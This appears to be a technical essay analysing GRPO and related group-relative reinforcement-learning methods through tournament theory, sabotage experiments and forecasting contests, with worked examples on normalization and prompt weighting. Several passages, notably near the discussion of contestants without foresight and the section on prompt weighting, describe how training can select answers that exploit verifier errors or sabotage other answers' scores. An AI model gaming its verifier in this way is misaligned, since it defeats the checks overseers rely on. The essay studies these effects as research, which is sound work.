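In *Tournaments and Office Politics*, Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2007) paid 160 students, in groups of eight, to prepare letters for 30 minutes. Each student printed letters, addressed the envelopes by hand and filled them. Everyone then counted the others' envelopes and rated their quality, as did a supervisor and a hired letter carrier who had no stake in the result. The researchers measured sabotage as the gap between the carrier's assessment and the students'.

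Some students earned $1 for each envelope, adjusted for quality. Others earned the same rate, plus a $25 bonus if they finished first. In a third version, the bonus was still offered, but pay and rank depended on the average of all eight assessments, so students could win it by marking down a rival.

| Pay scheme | Envelopes made | Adjusted for quality, letter carrier | Adjusted for quality, other workers |
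|---|---|---|---|
| Piece rate | 13.7 | 11.1 | 11.7 |
| Piece rate and $25 bonus | 14.8 | 12.3 | 11.3 |
| Piece rate and $25 bonus, workers' ratings count | 12.3 | 9.6 | 7.6 |

Output was about one envelope higher with the bonus, which is only weak evidence of greater effort (p = 0.06). When ratings counted, students credited each other with two fewer envelopes than the carrier did, and output fell below its piece-rate level. Students aimed their undercounting at people who had made more envelopes than they had, as the theory predicts.

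Another group could mark each other down but had no bonus to win. They behaved no differently from the ordinary piece-rate workers, so being able to hurt a colleague's pay was not enough to cause sabotage. But students competing for the bonus marked each other down by almost one envelope even when their ratings had no effect on pay. Carpenter and colleagues suggest this was an emotional response to competition, and estimate that it accounts for nearly half of the sabotage in the third scheme.

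*Sabotage in Tournaments*, another laboratory study, found that a wider gap between the winner's and loser's pay increased both effort and sabotage, as Lazear's model predicts. Evidence from outside the laboratory is more limited. Carpenter and colleagues cite a study in which football teams given a stronger incentive to win put more effort into attacking and played dirtier, but scored no more goals.

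People still sabotage less than would earn them the most money. In the envelope experiment, the most profitable report credited every rival with zero, but only nine reports did so and almost half of the counts were accurate. *Sabotage in Tournaments* found that people used the destructive option less when it was called "sabotage", even though the payoffs were the same. Scruples don't restrain a training algorithm, so it might follow the payoffs more closely than people do.

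Other parts of the human evidence apply less well to training. Output in the envelope experiment fell mainly because workers expected unfair treatment. Only 60% of those whose ratings counted towards the bonus thought that their colleagues would count honestly, compared with 88% of all participants. The drop in output disappears after controlling for this expectation. A policy in training doesn't hold back because it expects an unfair verifier, and it doesn't find good answers more tiring to write than bad ones. These experiments therefore give little support to predictions about training that rely on foresight or on effort being tiring.

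### Forecasting competitions

Forecasters can take more risk just by changing the number they report, which requires no extra effort. Suppose someone believes that an event has probability p and reports r. A common scoring rule gives 1 − (1 − r)² if the event happens and 1 − r² if it does not. The expected score is

1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²,

which is highest when r = p. Statisticians call a rule with this property proper. As *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) explains, forecasters who receive their proper scores as payment do best by reporting what they believe, but most real competitions give prizes only to the top of the ranking.

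Suppose two forecasters each put the chance of rain at 70%, and the one with the better score wins a prize. If both report 70%, they tie, and each has a 50% chance of the prize. A forecaster who reports 71% instead wins whenever it rains, which is 70% of the time, and gives up only 0.0001 of expected score. The other then has a reason to report 72%, and this continues until both report 100%. Each again has a 50% chance of winning, but their expected scores have fallen from 0.79 to 0.70.

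In a larger field, forecasting the less likely outcome can even improve a forecaster's chance of winning. If seven rivals report a 100% chance of rain, an eighth forecaster who does the same has a 12.5% chance of the prize, while one who reports 0% wins whenever it stays dry, which is 30% of the time.

Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, analysed forecasters who care about both their score and beating someone else. Such forecasters should typically exaggerate their reported probabilities towards zero or one. Anyone who takes these reports at face value will think the forecasters are overconfident, even if their private beliefs are well calibrated, meaning that events they consider 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.

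Entrants in real forecasting contests do exaggerate their probabilities. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* gives as an example of such misreporting the yearly contest to predict March Madness, the American college basketball tournament, run by Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning contests. According to *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024), winners of real competitions have repeatedly reported more extreme probabilities to improve their chances. Winners are a poor guide to how common the practice is, because bold forecasts that happen to come true finish first. The same paper proves that a forecaster who is far ahead should play safe, as a favourite does, by reporting less extreme probabilities than they believe.

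An organizer can keep a single prize and still make honesty the best policy by drawing the winner in a weighted lottery. With n entrants, entrant i could win with probability

1/n + (Sᵢ − the average score of the others)/n,

where S is the score from the rule above. These probabilities add up to 1. An entrant's chance of winning now rises in a straight line with their score, so the report with the best expected score also has the best chance of winning. Take eight forecasters who all believe 70%, seven of whom report it. If the top score wins, the eighth can raise their chance from 12.5% to 70% by reporting 100%. Under the lottery, the same exaggeration lowers it to 11.4%. The drawback is that the best forecaster often loses. With eight entrants and one event, even a perfect score never earns more than a 25% chance.

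*Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* describes a scheme that pays everyone and needs no lottery. In its simplest form, each forecaster receives their own score minus the average of the others' scores, which is the same formula as the RLOO advantage. Before any subsidy, the payments add up to zero, so forecasters compete for a fixed sum. They still do best by reporting honestly, because a forecaster's report has no effect on the scores subtracted from their own. The incentive to exaggerate thus comes from awarding the prize by rank, not from competing for a fixed sum. However, a forecaster who could spoil a rival's forecast would still profit from doing so.

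## When a group-relative reward is a tournament and when it is not

Group-relative training can become a contest in two ways. The advantage formula may depend on whether an answer finishes ahead of the others rather than on how well it scores, like a prize for the top forecaster. Or an answer may be able to change the rewards of the others in its group, like a forecaster who can spoil a rival's forecast. If neither is true, the other answers are used only to estimate an average.

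### Rewards that depend on one answer alone

Take an answer key, which scores each answer without regard to the rest, and the RLOO advantage. Write own(y) for the reward that answer y earns on average, after any random errors by the verifier, and μ for the average reward over everything the policy might write for the prompt. The expected advantage of y is then

own(y) − (expected mean reward of the others) = own(y) − μ.

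The other answers are drawn independently from the policy, so each has an expected reward of μ regardless of y. The Dr. GRPO advantage only multiplies the result by (G − 1)/G.

The quantity own(y) − μ has no term for winning or for the spread of scores. Suppose one style of answer always scores 0.5 and another scores 0 or 1 with equal probability. Both have the same expected advantage, so training has no tendency to favour either.

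A single update can still look like a round-robin. Rearranging the mean-centred update gives

Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̄) ∇log π(yᵢ) = (1/G) Σ (rᵢ − rⱼ)(∇log π(yᵢ) − ∇log π(yⱼ)),

where the sum on the right runs over all pairs in the group. In each pair, the update makes the winner more likely and the loser less likely. But the stakes equal the margin, so a narrow win is worth little and a heavy defeat costs a lot, which is why gambling doesn't pay.

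Statisticians call an average over pairs like this a U-statistic. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) uses this form to compare the group-mean baseline with no baseline and with an oracle that uses the exact μ. It proves that the group-mean version has the oracle property, meaning that it performs like the oracle despite estimating μ. This result is the strongest mathematical support for the view that subtracting the mean only reduces noise.

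*Le Critique* (2026), a paper on training a separate baseline model, states that a baseline adds no bias if, at each token, the information it uses is independent of that token given the text so far. To meet this condition, the baseline can't use later tokens of the same answer or the verifier's feedback on that answer. It can use the rewards of other answers if the verifier scores each answer separately.

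The scores don't have to be independent. Bereket and Leskovec study models that predict the chance that an experiment will succeed. Every prediction in a group is graded against the same random result, so a surprising result lowers most of the scores together. They show that the expected mean-centred advantage is still (G − 1)/G times the true one, because the formula holds for each possible result and averaging over the results preserves it. Dividing by the standard deviation breaks the proof, because the divisor then varies with the result.

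### Two answers and a standard deviation

With two answers, GRPO is an exact rank-order tournament. If r₁ is larger than r₂, the mean lies halfway between them and the standard deviation is half the gap, so

A₁ = ((r₁ − r₂)/2) / ((r₁ − r₂)/2) = +1 and A₂ = −1.

The prizes are fixed at +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, a spread of 2, and a tie gives 0. Scores of 0.51 and 0.50 therefore lead to the same prizes as scores of 1 and 0. The expected advantage of an answer is its chance of winning minus its chance of losing.

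Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, point out that this is the quantity used in Nash learning from human feedback, a method that trains on pairwise preferences and whose goal is the equilibrium of a two-player game. They also work out the final policy when GRPO includes its usual penalty, of strength β, for drifting from a reference model. If a question has two possible answers and one always scores higher, that policy gives the better one a probability of at least 1 − β. A widely used training library had a default β of 0.04, which gives the better answer a probability of at least 96%, however small the difference in score.

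A tournament rewards whatever wins more often, which need not be what scores higher on average. Dekel and Scotchmer (1999), in *On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games*, give three gambles that show this. Each has an average of 1:

- The steady gamble always scores 1.
- The usually good gamble scores 1.5 two times in three and otherwise 0.
- The long shot scores 2.5 one time in three and otherwise 0.25.

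If these were three styles of answer, mean-centred training would favour none of them. In pairs under GRPO, the usually good style beats the steady one two times in three, the steady style beats the long shot two times in three, and the long shot beats the usually good one five times in nine. No style beats both of the others, and the most variable one loses to the least variable. Pairwise contests therefore don't favour risk as such, but they can favour a style with a lower average. If the usually good style scored 1.2 instead of 1.5, its average would drop to 0.8, but it would still beat the steady style two times in three.

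Pass/fail rewards remove this problem. With two answers and rewards of 0 or 1, A₁ equals r₁ − r₂, which is twice the mean-centred advantage. Order and margin then carry the same information, and a tournament trains the policy in the same direction as a method with no contest. Order and margin can carry different information only if at least three scores are possible, as with partial credit, a judge's marks out of ten, or a length penalty.

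### Larger groups

With three or more answers, GRPO isn't a rank-order tournament, because the advantages depend on the margins between scores. Two groups with the same order of finish show the difference:

| Rewards | GRPO advantages |
|---|---|
| 1, 0.9, 0 | +0.82, +0.59, −1.41 |
| 1, 0.1, 0 | +1.41, −0.59, −0.82 |

The middle answer ranks second in both groups, so a rank-order tournament would give it the same prize in each. But training makes it more likely in the first group and less likely in the second.

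GRPO also differs from a plain average, because each answer's reward affects the standard deviation by which the program divides. A very high score raises this divisor as well as the answer's lead over the group mean, so further increases in the score add less and less to its advantage. How much a variable score helps or hurts therefore depends on the other scores in the group. This effect fades as the group grows. Vojnovic and Yun show that, in the limit, the divisor depends only on the policy and the expected advantage is (own(y) − μ)/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of rewards across all the policy's answers. When each answer's score is independent of the others', σ is the same for every answer to a prompt, so the reward is no longer a tournament. The division still matters because σ shrinks as the policy concentrates on one answer, which gives the reward more weight relative to the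 penalty for drifting. For a question with two possible answers, the better one ends up with a probability of at least 1/(1 + β²), or 99.8% when β is 0.04.

Pass/fail rewards need no such limit. Suppose the verifier's result for y is independent of the results for the other answers. The number of passes among the others then has nothing to do with y, so on average a pass earns some amount a and a fail loses some amount b, whichever answer it is. The expected advantage is

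own(y) · a − (1 − own(y)) · b = (a + b) · own(y) − b.

The advantages in a group add up to zero, so an answer's expected advantage must average zero over the policy's answers. It therefore equals (a + b)(own(y) − μ), which is the mean-centred result with a different multiplier. For a group of eight, the multiplier is 1.86 if the policy passes half the time and 2.33 if it passes a tenth of the time, compared with a constant 0.875 under mean-centred training. Standard-deviation normalization therefore changes how much each prompt counts, but not which of its answers gain. Dividing by the standard deviation does not reintroduce a contest when answers are graded pass/fail against an answer key or a fixed test suite, which is the most common use of GRPO.

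### Rewards built from ranks and win rates

Some designers make the reward itself a contest. If a judge model is better at comparing two answers than at scoring one, it can compare every pair in the group, and each answer's reward is the share of the others it beats. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) propose this method, which they call Self-Play Preference Optimization, in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They do so because preferences collected from many people may be circular, with answer a preferred to c, c to d and d to a, and no single score per answer can represent that.

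Such rewards are tournament prizes whichever advantage formula the program uses. If the judge can put eight answers in order without ties, their win rates are always 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1. The mean is always ½ and the standard deviation is always 0.33, so subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation only shifts and stretches a fixed prize scale. Under GRPO, the prizes run from +1.53 for first place to −1.53 for last, in equal steps of 0.44.

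Evenly spaced prizes reward variability less than a single top prize does. An answer's expected win rate is its chance of beating one random answer from the policy, whatever the group size. If every answer's scores are normally distributed with the same average, an answer with more variable scores still wins half of its comparisons, so the extra variability gains it nothing. A reward for first place alone would favour the more variable answer.

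### Rewards that depend on the other answers

Training for correctness alone tends to make a model repeat the same answers, so designers often add a bonus for answers that differ from the rest of their group. Other designers reward a group for matching the spread of opinion in a population, or for containing at least one correct answer. In each case, changing one answer changes the rewards of the others, so the group mean is no longer independent of that answer.

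Gao and colleagues work out the consequence with two quantities. The first is own(y), as before, now averaged over the rest of the group as well. The second is the externality,

ext(y) = the expected total reward of the other G − 1 answers when one answer is y.

The expected RLOO advantage of y is its own expected reward minus the expected mean of the others, which is now

own(y) − ext(y)/(G − 1).

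A baseline from outside the group, as in plain REINFORCE, does not depend on y, so subtracting it leaves own(y). The gradient of the group's average reward includes contributions from all G answers, because a small change in the policy affects them all. Each answer contributes its effect on the whole group's reward, own(y) + ext(y), divided by G. These G equal contributions sum to own(y) + ext(y).

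All three are versions of own(y) + α · ext(y), with different weights on the externality:

- α = +1 for the true gradient of the group's average reward
- α = 0 for REINFORCE
- α = −1/(G − 1) for mean-centred training, which Gao and colleagues call GRPO

With ordinary rewards, ext(y) is the same for every y, so it has no effect on the expected update. The three then agree in direction, as they must for the classical argument to hold. With group-dependent rewards, mean-centred training gives the externality the wrong sign. It favours answers that lower the other answers' rewards and penalizes answers that raise them.

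Gao and colleagues illustrate this with two answers of quality 0.8 and a reward of

quality × (1 + 2 × distance),

where the distance is 1 if the answers differ and 0 if they coincide. A method called DARLING uses a reward of this form. Two different answers earn 2.4 each, and two copies of the same answer earn 0.8 each. Either way, both rewards equal their mean, so both advantages are zero. The bonus triples the reward for being different, but it has no effect on training.

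If the two answers differ in quality, the bonus does harm. The first answer's advantage is half the difference in quality, multiplied by (1 + 2 × distance). With qualities of 0.8 and 0.6, the advantage is 0.1 when the answers are nearly identical and 0.3 when they are completely different. The update therefore pushes the policy towards the better answer hardest when the pair is most diverse, and a larger bonus strengthens the push.

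Mean-centred training keeps part of a bonus for differing when groups have more than two answers. When two answers both earn the bonus, an answer's total effect on the others' bonuses is as large as its own bonus, so the weight on the bonus is 1 + α. This weight is 2 in the true gradient and (G − 2)/(G − 1) in mean-centred training. Training therefore keeps none of the true weight in groups of two, a third in groups of four and three sevenths in groups of eight, and always less than half. A designer can compensate by multiplying the bonus by 3 in groups of four or by 7/3 in groups of eight, but no multiplier helps in groups of two. No multiplier fully corrects a reward like DARLING's at any group size, because the better of two answers earns more from the same distance. This difference shifts reward from one answer to another without adding to the total, and mean-centred training amplifies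 the shift.

Training gets no signal from a reward that gives every answer 1 whenever at least one answer in the group is correct, because all rewards in the group are then equal. Win rates within a group always add up to the same total, so no policy can raise their average, and the true gradient of that average is zero. Mean-centred training can still learn from win rates, but only how to beat the other answers in the group.

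Gao and colleagues propose an estimator called Team-GRPO, which sets α to +1. Write R for the total reward of the group and R₋ₖ for the total when the program removes answer k and recomputes the other rewards without it. The advantage is

Aₖ = R − (G/(G − 1)) · R₋ₖ,

which is G times the change that answer k makes to the group's mean reward. The subtracted term doesn't depend on answer k, so it leaves the expected update alone. For ordinary rewards, the formula reduces to the RLOO advantage. In groups of two, removing one answer leaves nothing to compare the other with, so the program subtracts an estimate of the total instead. In the example above, the totals are 4.8 for different answers and 1.6 for identical ones. With an estimate of 3.2, both answers would get +1.6 if they differ and −1.6 if they coincide.

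Team-GRPO needs no extra model calls when the reward compares answers in pairs, but a judge that scores the whole set has to run G more times. In exact calculations for groups of four or more, Team-GRPO's updates have 1.1 to 2.1 times the variance of RLOO's.

Whether α = +1 is the right weight depends on what the designer wants. A designer might prefer to credit each answer only for its own reward, which is α = 0. But it is hard to think of a reason to reward an answer for lowering the others' scores, and Gao and colleagues argue that no designer intends it. GAPO penalizes answers that are common in their group. Its reward formula doesn't contain the model's parameters, and according to Gao and colleagues, the GAPO paper argued that the update therefore stays unbiased. But the bias comes in through the baseline.

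The cases sort as follows:

| Reward | Advantage | What training credits on average | Contest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on the answer alone | Mean-centred | own(y) − μ | No |
| Pass/fail, independent results | GRPO, any group size | own(y) − μ, with a multiplier for each prompt | No |
| At least three possible scores | GRPO, two answers | Chance of winning minus chance of losing | Yes |
| At least three possible scores | GRPO, larger groups | Margins relative to the group's spread | In part |
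| Win rate | Any | Chance of beating a random answer | Yes |
| Depends on the other answers | Mean-centred | own(y) − ext(y)/(G − 1) | Yes |

### Contestants without effort or foresight

One objection to calling a group-relative reward a contest is that the conclusions of tournament theory may not carry over. Economists built the theory for separate people who weigh the prize against the effort of winning it and anticipate what their rivals will do. The answers in a group all come from one policy, with no effort to weigh and no anticipation of the other answers.

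The objection rules out applying some of the theory. The advantage formulas contain no penalty for effort, unless a designer adds one for length, so there is no balance between effort and reward for noise to upset. Hvide's result, in which equal players gamble so that both can work less, does not carry over, because its mechanism requires players to dislike effort and have foresight, and nothing in training corresponds to these.

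Other tournament results require only selection. In Dekel and Scotchmer's model, each player inherits one gamble and never chooses. The winner of each group leaves offspring that inherit the same gamble, and the losers leave none. Training similarly makes high-scoring answers more common, though the answers have no goals.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) makes this comparison exact with the Price equation, which George Price devised in 1970 to describe changes in gene frequency. The basic form of the equation sets the change in a trait's average level equal to the covariance between the trait and reproductive success. In training, the advantage takes the place of reproductive success. A trait therefore spreads if the answers that have it tend to receive higher advantages, even if the verifier never measures it. Risk-taking and sabotage can spread this way.

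This reading affects the five predictions differently. The noise prediction still holds, but for a simpler reason. If a verifier wrongly rejects 10% of correct answers and wrongly accepts 20% of wrong ones, the average reward gap between correct and wrong answers falls from 1 to 0.7, and learning slows. Widening the prize spread has the same effect as taking larger steps, which amplifies the noise along with the signal. The shared-shock prediction also holds, and dividing by the standard deviation extends it to shocks that multiply every score in a group. If a judge halves all the scores, for example, the advantages don't change.

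The prediction about risk still holds when the advantage or the reward depends on rank. Group size and the number of prizes then determine which gamble spreads. Suppose only the winner of each group leaves offspring. The long shot, which scores 2.5 one time in three, beats a steady rival only a third of the time, so in groups of two it dies out. In a group of eight with seven steady rivals, it still wins a third of the time, far more than an equal share of one eighth, so it spreads. Dekel and Scotchmer prove that in large enough groups selection favours the gamble with the better chance of very high scores. GRPO is less extreme because it gives some weight to every answer, not only the winner.

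Training also favours gaming without a contest, because an answer that triggers an exploitable error has a higher own(y) under every formula. Even then, a trick should gain less as it spreads, because a common trick raises μ and so lowers own(y) − μ for every answer that uses it. A better test is whether the gap between the advantages of a cheating answer and an honest one depends on the rest of the group, as it does in a contest. Under mean-centred training with ordinary rewards, that gap stays the same however many other answers cheat.

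Training can select for sabotage only when one answer can affect another's score, which is impossible when answers are graded against an answer key. Where it is possible, sabotage may spread even though the policy is only lowering its own scores. Suppose every answer would otherwise score 1, and a habit lowers the score of the answer that has it by 0.1 and the score of one other answer in its group by 0.5. In a group of two where one answer has the habit, that answer scores 0.9 and the other scores 0.5, so their mean-centred advantages are +0.2 and −0.2. The habit spreads until every answer has it and scores 0.4. In a group of eight, the habit lowers the average of the other seven answers by only 0.5/7, or about 0.07, which is less than the 0.1 that the answer with the habit loses, so the habit dies out. With a baseline from outside the group, it dies out at any group size.

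### Equilibrium with a single policy

The sabotage example also shows why answers can compete even when the same policy writes them all. Each update credits an answer as if the other answers in its group were fixed, although the update changes how the policy writes all of them.

Gao and colleagues turn this into a general result about G players, each with its own copy of the model. Player k receives its own reward plus α times the rewards of the others. If all the copies are identical, the expected update with that α is exactly the direction in which player k would adjust its own copy to increase its payoff. Training is thus a form of self-play. It settles only where all the answers that the policy still gives have the same expected payoff, which is the first condition for an equilibrium in which all players use the same policy. In mean-centred training, the payoffs add up to zero, but that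 alone doesn't make it a contest, because they also add up to zero with ordinary rewards, where each player does best by maximizing its own score.

Swamy and colleagues prove a stronger result for win rates, that training a single policy is enough to find the equilibrium of a two-player contest. The usual method trains two policies against each other, which is unstable and takes twice the memory. Two copies that start out identical and have mirror-image payoffs receive identical updates, so they never diverge and the second is redundant. With the circular preferences between a, c and d, the equilibrium gives each answer a third of the time, and training can find this mixture without any strategic anticipation.

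A similar result holds for the cooperative case. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) studies players who share one payoff and follow the same strategy, as they do when α is +1. At any local optimum of such training, no player could improve the payoff by deviating alone. Several players could sometimes improve it by deviating together in different ways, but answers drawn independently from a single policy can't coordinate like that.

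These theorems describe where training can settle, but it may not settle at all. Swamy and colleagues' guarantee covers the average of all the policies produced during training, while the latest policy may keep cycling among a, c and d. Mean-centred training on a reward like DARLING's can also fail to settle in groups of more than two, because its update isn't the gradient of any objective. In simpler cases with a known equilibrium, Gao and colleagues' trained models did end up close to it.

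## How dividing by the standard deviation changes the payoff to risk

GRPO is hardest to classify when a group has more than two answers and the verifier can give more than two scores. A high score then raises the group's standard deviation as well as the answer's lead over the group mean, so training favours steady scores for answers that tend to beat their group and variable scores for answers that tend to trail it. Tournament theory similarly predicts that favourites will avoid risk and underdogs will seek it.

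### The payoff curve

Take one answer and hold the other G − 1 rewards in its group fixed. Let m be their mean and s their population standard deviation, so that s here leaves out the answer itself. Let d be the answer's own reward minus m. Including the answer moves the group mean to m + d/G, which leaves the answer d(G − 1)/G above it. The variance of the whole group is

(G − 1)s²/G + (G − 1)d²/G².

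The first term comes from the spread among the other answers and the second from the gap between them and this one. Dividing d(G − 1)/G by the square root of this variance gives the GRPO advantage:

A = √(G − 1) · d / √(d² + G·s²).

The lead d appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the advantage. While d is small compared with √G·s, the advantage rises almost linearly with d. As d grows, the advantage flattens out and never exceeds √(G − 1), which is 1.73 in a group of four and 2.65 in a group of eight. Below the mean, the curve is the same with the signs reversed, so it is concave for answers above the mean and convex for answers below it.

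Group size determines how strongly the curve bends. With two answers, s is zero and the formula gives +1 or −1 whatever the margin, so the advantage depends only on which answer scored higher. In a very large group, d² is negligible beside G·s², and the advantage approaches d/s, which is a straight line in d.

Suppose an answer is in a group of four, and the other three rewards have a standard deviation of 1. If the answer is guaranteed to score 1 point above their mean, its advantage is 0.77. If it instead has an even chance of scoring 1 point below or 3 points above, its average lead is still 1 point, but its advantage is either −0.77 or 1.44, which averages 0.33. Risk helps an answer that is behind on average. A guaranteed deficit of 1 point gives an advantage of −0.77, while an even chance of scoring 3 points below or 1 point above gives an average advantage of −0.33. Mean-centred training,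 which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, would give an average advantage of 0.75 in both leading cases and −0.75 in both trailing cases.

| Group size | Certain lead of 1 | Even gamble between −1 and +3 | Certain lead worth as much as the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

The effect nearly vanishes in a group of 64 answers, but at the common group size of eight, the gamble still reduces a leading answer's advantage by about two fifths. In a group of four, a leading style of answer could give up three fifths of its lead to avoid the gamble and do no worse. A trailing style can benefit from risk even if it lowers its average quality. In the same group, a style that scores either 3.5 points below the others or 0.5 above them averages 1.5 points below, yet it earns −0.54, which is better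 than the −0.77 for a style that is always 1 point below.

All the answers come from one policy, so as training makes a better style more common, the group mean rises and the style's average lead over it shrinks to zero. At that point, a symmetrical gamble neither gains nor loses on average, because the two halves of the curve mirror each other.

Lopsided gambles still matter at that point. Consider a style that finishes 1 point above the others nine times in ten and 9 points below them one time in ten. Its average lead is zero, so mean-centred training does not favour it on average. In a group of eight where the others have a standard deviation of 1, GRPO gives it an expected advantage of +0.54. The reverse style, with frequent small losses and a rare large win, gets −0.54. GRPO gives too little weight to both rare disasters and rare triumphs. With 64 answers, the figures are still +0.29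 and −0.29.

The curve bends only because an answer's own reward enters the divisor. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that leaves an answer's own reward out of both the baseline and the divisor. With an ordinary mean and standard deviation, the advantage would then be d/s at every group size, and a gamble would have the same expected advantage as a certain reward equal to its average. But s can be close to zero in a small group, and then nothing limits the advantage.

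### What one extreme score does to the rest

The limit of √(G − 1) protects training from a runaway score, at a cost to the other answers. Suppose a judge marks four answers out of ten and gives them 5, 6, 7 and 6. The GRPO advantages are −1.41, 0, +1.41 and 0. Now suppose a fault in the program records the last mark as 100:

| Recorded marks | GRPO advantages |
|---|---|
| 5, 6, 7, 6 | −1.41, 0, +1.41, 0 |
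| 5, 6, 7, 100 | −0.60, −0.58, −0.55, +1.73 |

The faulty mark gives an advantage of only 1.73, and a mark of a million would give no more. But the answer marked 7 now becomes less likely, almost as fast as the answer marked 5. The gap between their advantages has fallen from 2.83 to 0.05. Li and colleagues prove that such gaps shrink to zero as one score becomes more extreme, if the other scores stay fixed.

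Mean-centred training keeps the gap of 2 points between the best and worst of the three ordinary answers, but it gives the faulty answer an advantage of 70.5, which would dominate the update. Replacing the mean with a more robust average, such as the median, does not solve the problem, because if every answer shares one divisor, either the extreme answer's advantage grows without limit or the differences among the others disappear. Li and colleagues therefore compress large deviations before computing the divisor.

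Under GRPO, an answer can affect the advantages of the others without affecting their rewards. This effect is weaker than sabotage, because an answer's expected advantage depends on its own score and the natural spread of its rivals' scores. Removing the differences between two answers does not benefit a third.

### Pass/fail rewards and pass marks

The bend in the payoff curve doesn't matter when the verifier passes or fails each answer independently. The reward then has only two possible values, so the expected advantage rises linearly with the chance of passing. A style that passes 40% of the time gets the same expected advantage whether its answers are a mix of brilliant and terrible or all middling. When one random event decides the grades of the whole group, dividing by the standard deviation can distort the expected advantages, and Bereket and Leskovec attribute overconfident forecasts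 to this distortion.

Variable quality can still help an answer pass. Suppose a judge marks answers out of ten and anything above 7 passes. If quality follows a normal distribution with an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 1, an answer passes 16% of the time. With the same average and a standard deviation of 2, it passes 31% of the time. Even with an average of 5.5, the more variable style would pass 23% of the time, so training would favor it over the style with the better average.

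When typical quality is above the pass mark, the steadier style has the advantage instead. With an average of 8, it passes 84% of the time and the erratic style passes 69%. Training on a fixed pass mark may therefore reward variability on prompts that the model usually fails and consistency on prompts that it usually passes.

As with the salesperson's fixed quota, this preference does not require rivals. REINFORCE would produce it with one answer per prompt, so more variable answers on hard prompts are not in themselves evidence that GRPO creates a contest.

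### Which prompts count most

With pass/fail rewards, the division still changes how much each prompt counts. Let p be the probability that the policy passes the prompt. In a very large group, the standard deviation of the rewards settles at √(p(1 − p)), so the expected update becomes

∇p / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇[2·arcsin(√p)].

Mean-centred training raises the average of p over the prompts, while GRPO raises the average of 2·arcsin(√p). Statisticians have long applied this transformation to percentages because it makes the random error about the same size whether the percentage is high or low. Bay and Yearick credit the result for GRPO to Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng.

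The transformation is steepest near 0 and 1. Raising a problem's pass rate from 1% to 2% increases the GRPO objective by 0.083, about four times as much as raising another problem's from 50% to 51%. In mean-centred training, the two improvements count equally. Easy problems get the same extra weight as hard ones, so going from 98% to 99% also counts about four times as much as going from 50% to 51%.

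Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that several other methods also amount to choosing a function of p. Imitating only the correct answers in a sampled batch raises something close to log p, which favours hard problems far more strongly than GRPO does and gives no extra weight to easy ones. Dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation raises something close to the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)).

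Real groups are too small to reach these limits. When p is 1%, a group of eight usually contains no pass and so gives no signal. When it contains one, the advantage can't exceed 2.65. The table shows the weight that GRPO puts on a small improvement in p.

| Probability of passing | Very large groups | Groups of eight |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.86 |
| 10% or 90% | 3.33 | 2.33 |
| 5% or 95% | 4.59 | 2.47 |
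| 1% or 99% | 10.05 | 2.61 |

In groups of eight, then, the most extreme prompts count about 1.4 times as much as an evenly split one, where the formula for large groups would suggest no limit. Bay and Yearick give a simple correction. A group of size G achieves roughly

1 − 1/(8Gp(1 − p))

of the large-group weight. The approximation is poor for small groups and extreme prompts. For eight answers and a 5% pass rate it gives 0.67, while the exact figure is 0.54. Reaching 95% of the large-group weight takes 11 answers for a prompt that the model passes half the time and 69 for one that it passes 5% of the time.

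Bay and Yearick calculated how much of the total update would come from Big-Math problems that the model solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time. With very large groups, the share is 13.9% under mean-centred training and 24.7% under GRPO. In a simulation with groups of eight, the shares were 14.3% and 17.0%.

In that simulation, each of 6,000 prompts had its own single parameter, so unlike in a language model, progress on one prompt couldn't help or hurt another. After 150 steps, the average pass rate on the hardest quarter of prompts was 0.99 under GRPO and 0.88 under mean-centred training. Some of this gap may come from larger steps, since dividing by a standard deviation of at most 0.5 at least doubles every advantage.

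Researchers disagree about whether the extra weight is a fault. Liu and colleagues removed the division partly to avoid it. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends the division as an adaptive step size, which takes larger steps on prompts where the rewards vary little. Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer any other function to p itself, but they point out that all these functions reach their maximum when the model answers every prompt correctly. The choice of function matters when a model can't reach that point and has to improve on some prompts at the expense of others. Extra weight on hard prompts also increases the effect of verifier errors there, including when the verifier wrongly accepts a rare trick.

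### The bias in mixed groups

A separate argument holds that small groups give hard prompts too little weight. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, consider only mixed groups, those with at least one pass and one fail, because unanimous groups teach nothing. Looking only at mixed groups distorts the baseline. If the model passes a prompt 5% of the time, the average pass rate in mixed groups of eight is

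(p − p⁸)/(1 − (1 − p)⁸ − p⁸) = 14.9%,

so the group mean is about three times too high. For easy prompts it is too low by the same amount. Yang and colleagues conclude that correct answers to hard prompts receive too little credit and wrong answers to easy prompts too little blame.

The calculation is right, but it doesn't show that mean-centred training pushes the policy in the wrong direction. The paper notes that the error averages to zero over all groups. In the example, a correct answer in a mixed group has an average advantage of 0.83, compared with 0.95 when computed from the true pass rate. This difference is just the constant factor of seven eighths that separates mean-centred training from RLOO at every level of difficulty.

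Restricting training to mixed groups would not change the direction of the average update either. Unanimous groups contribute zero to that average, so leaving them out only makes it larger. If a program resampled the 5% prompt until it got a mixed group, the expected update would roughly triple in size. The prompt would then have more influence on training, even though the credit for each correct answer looks too low.

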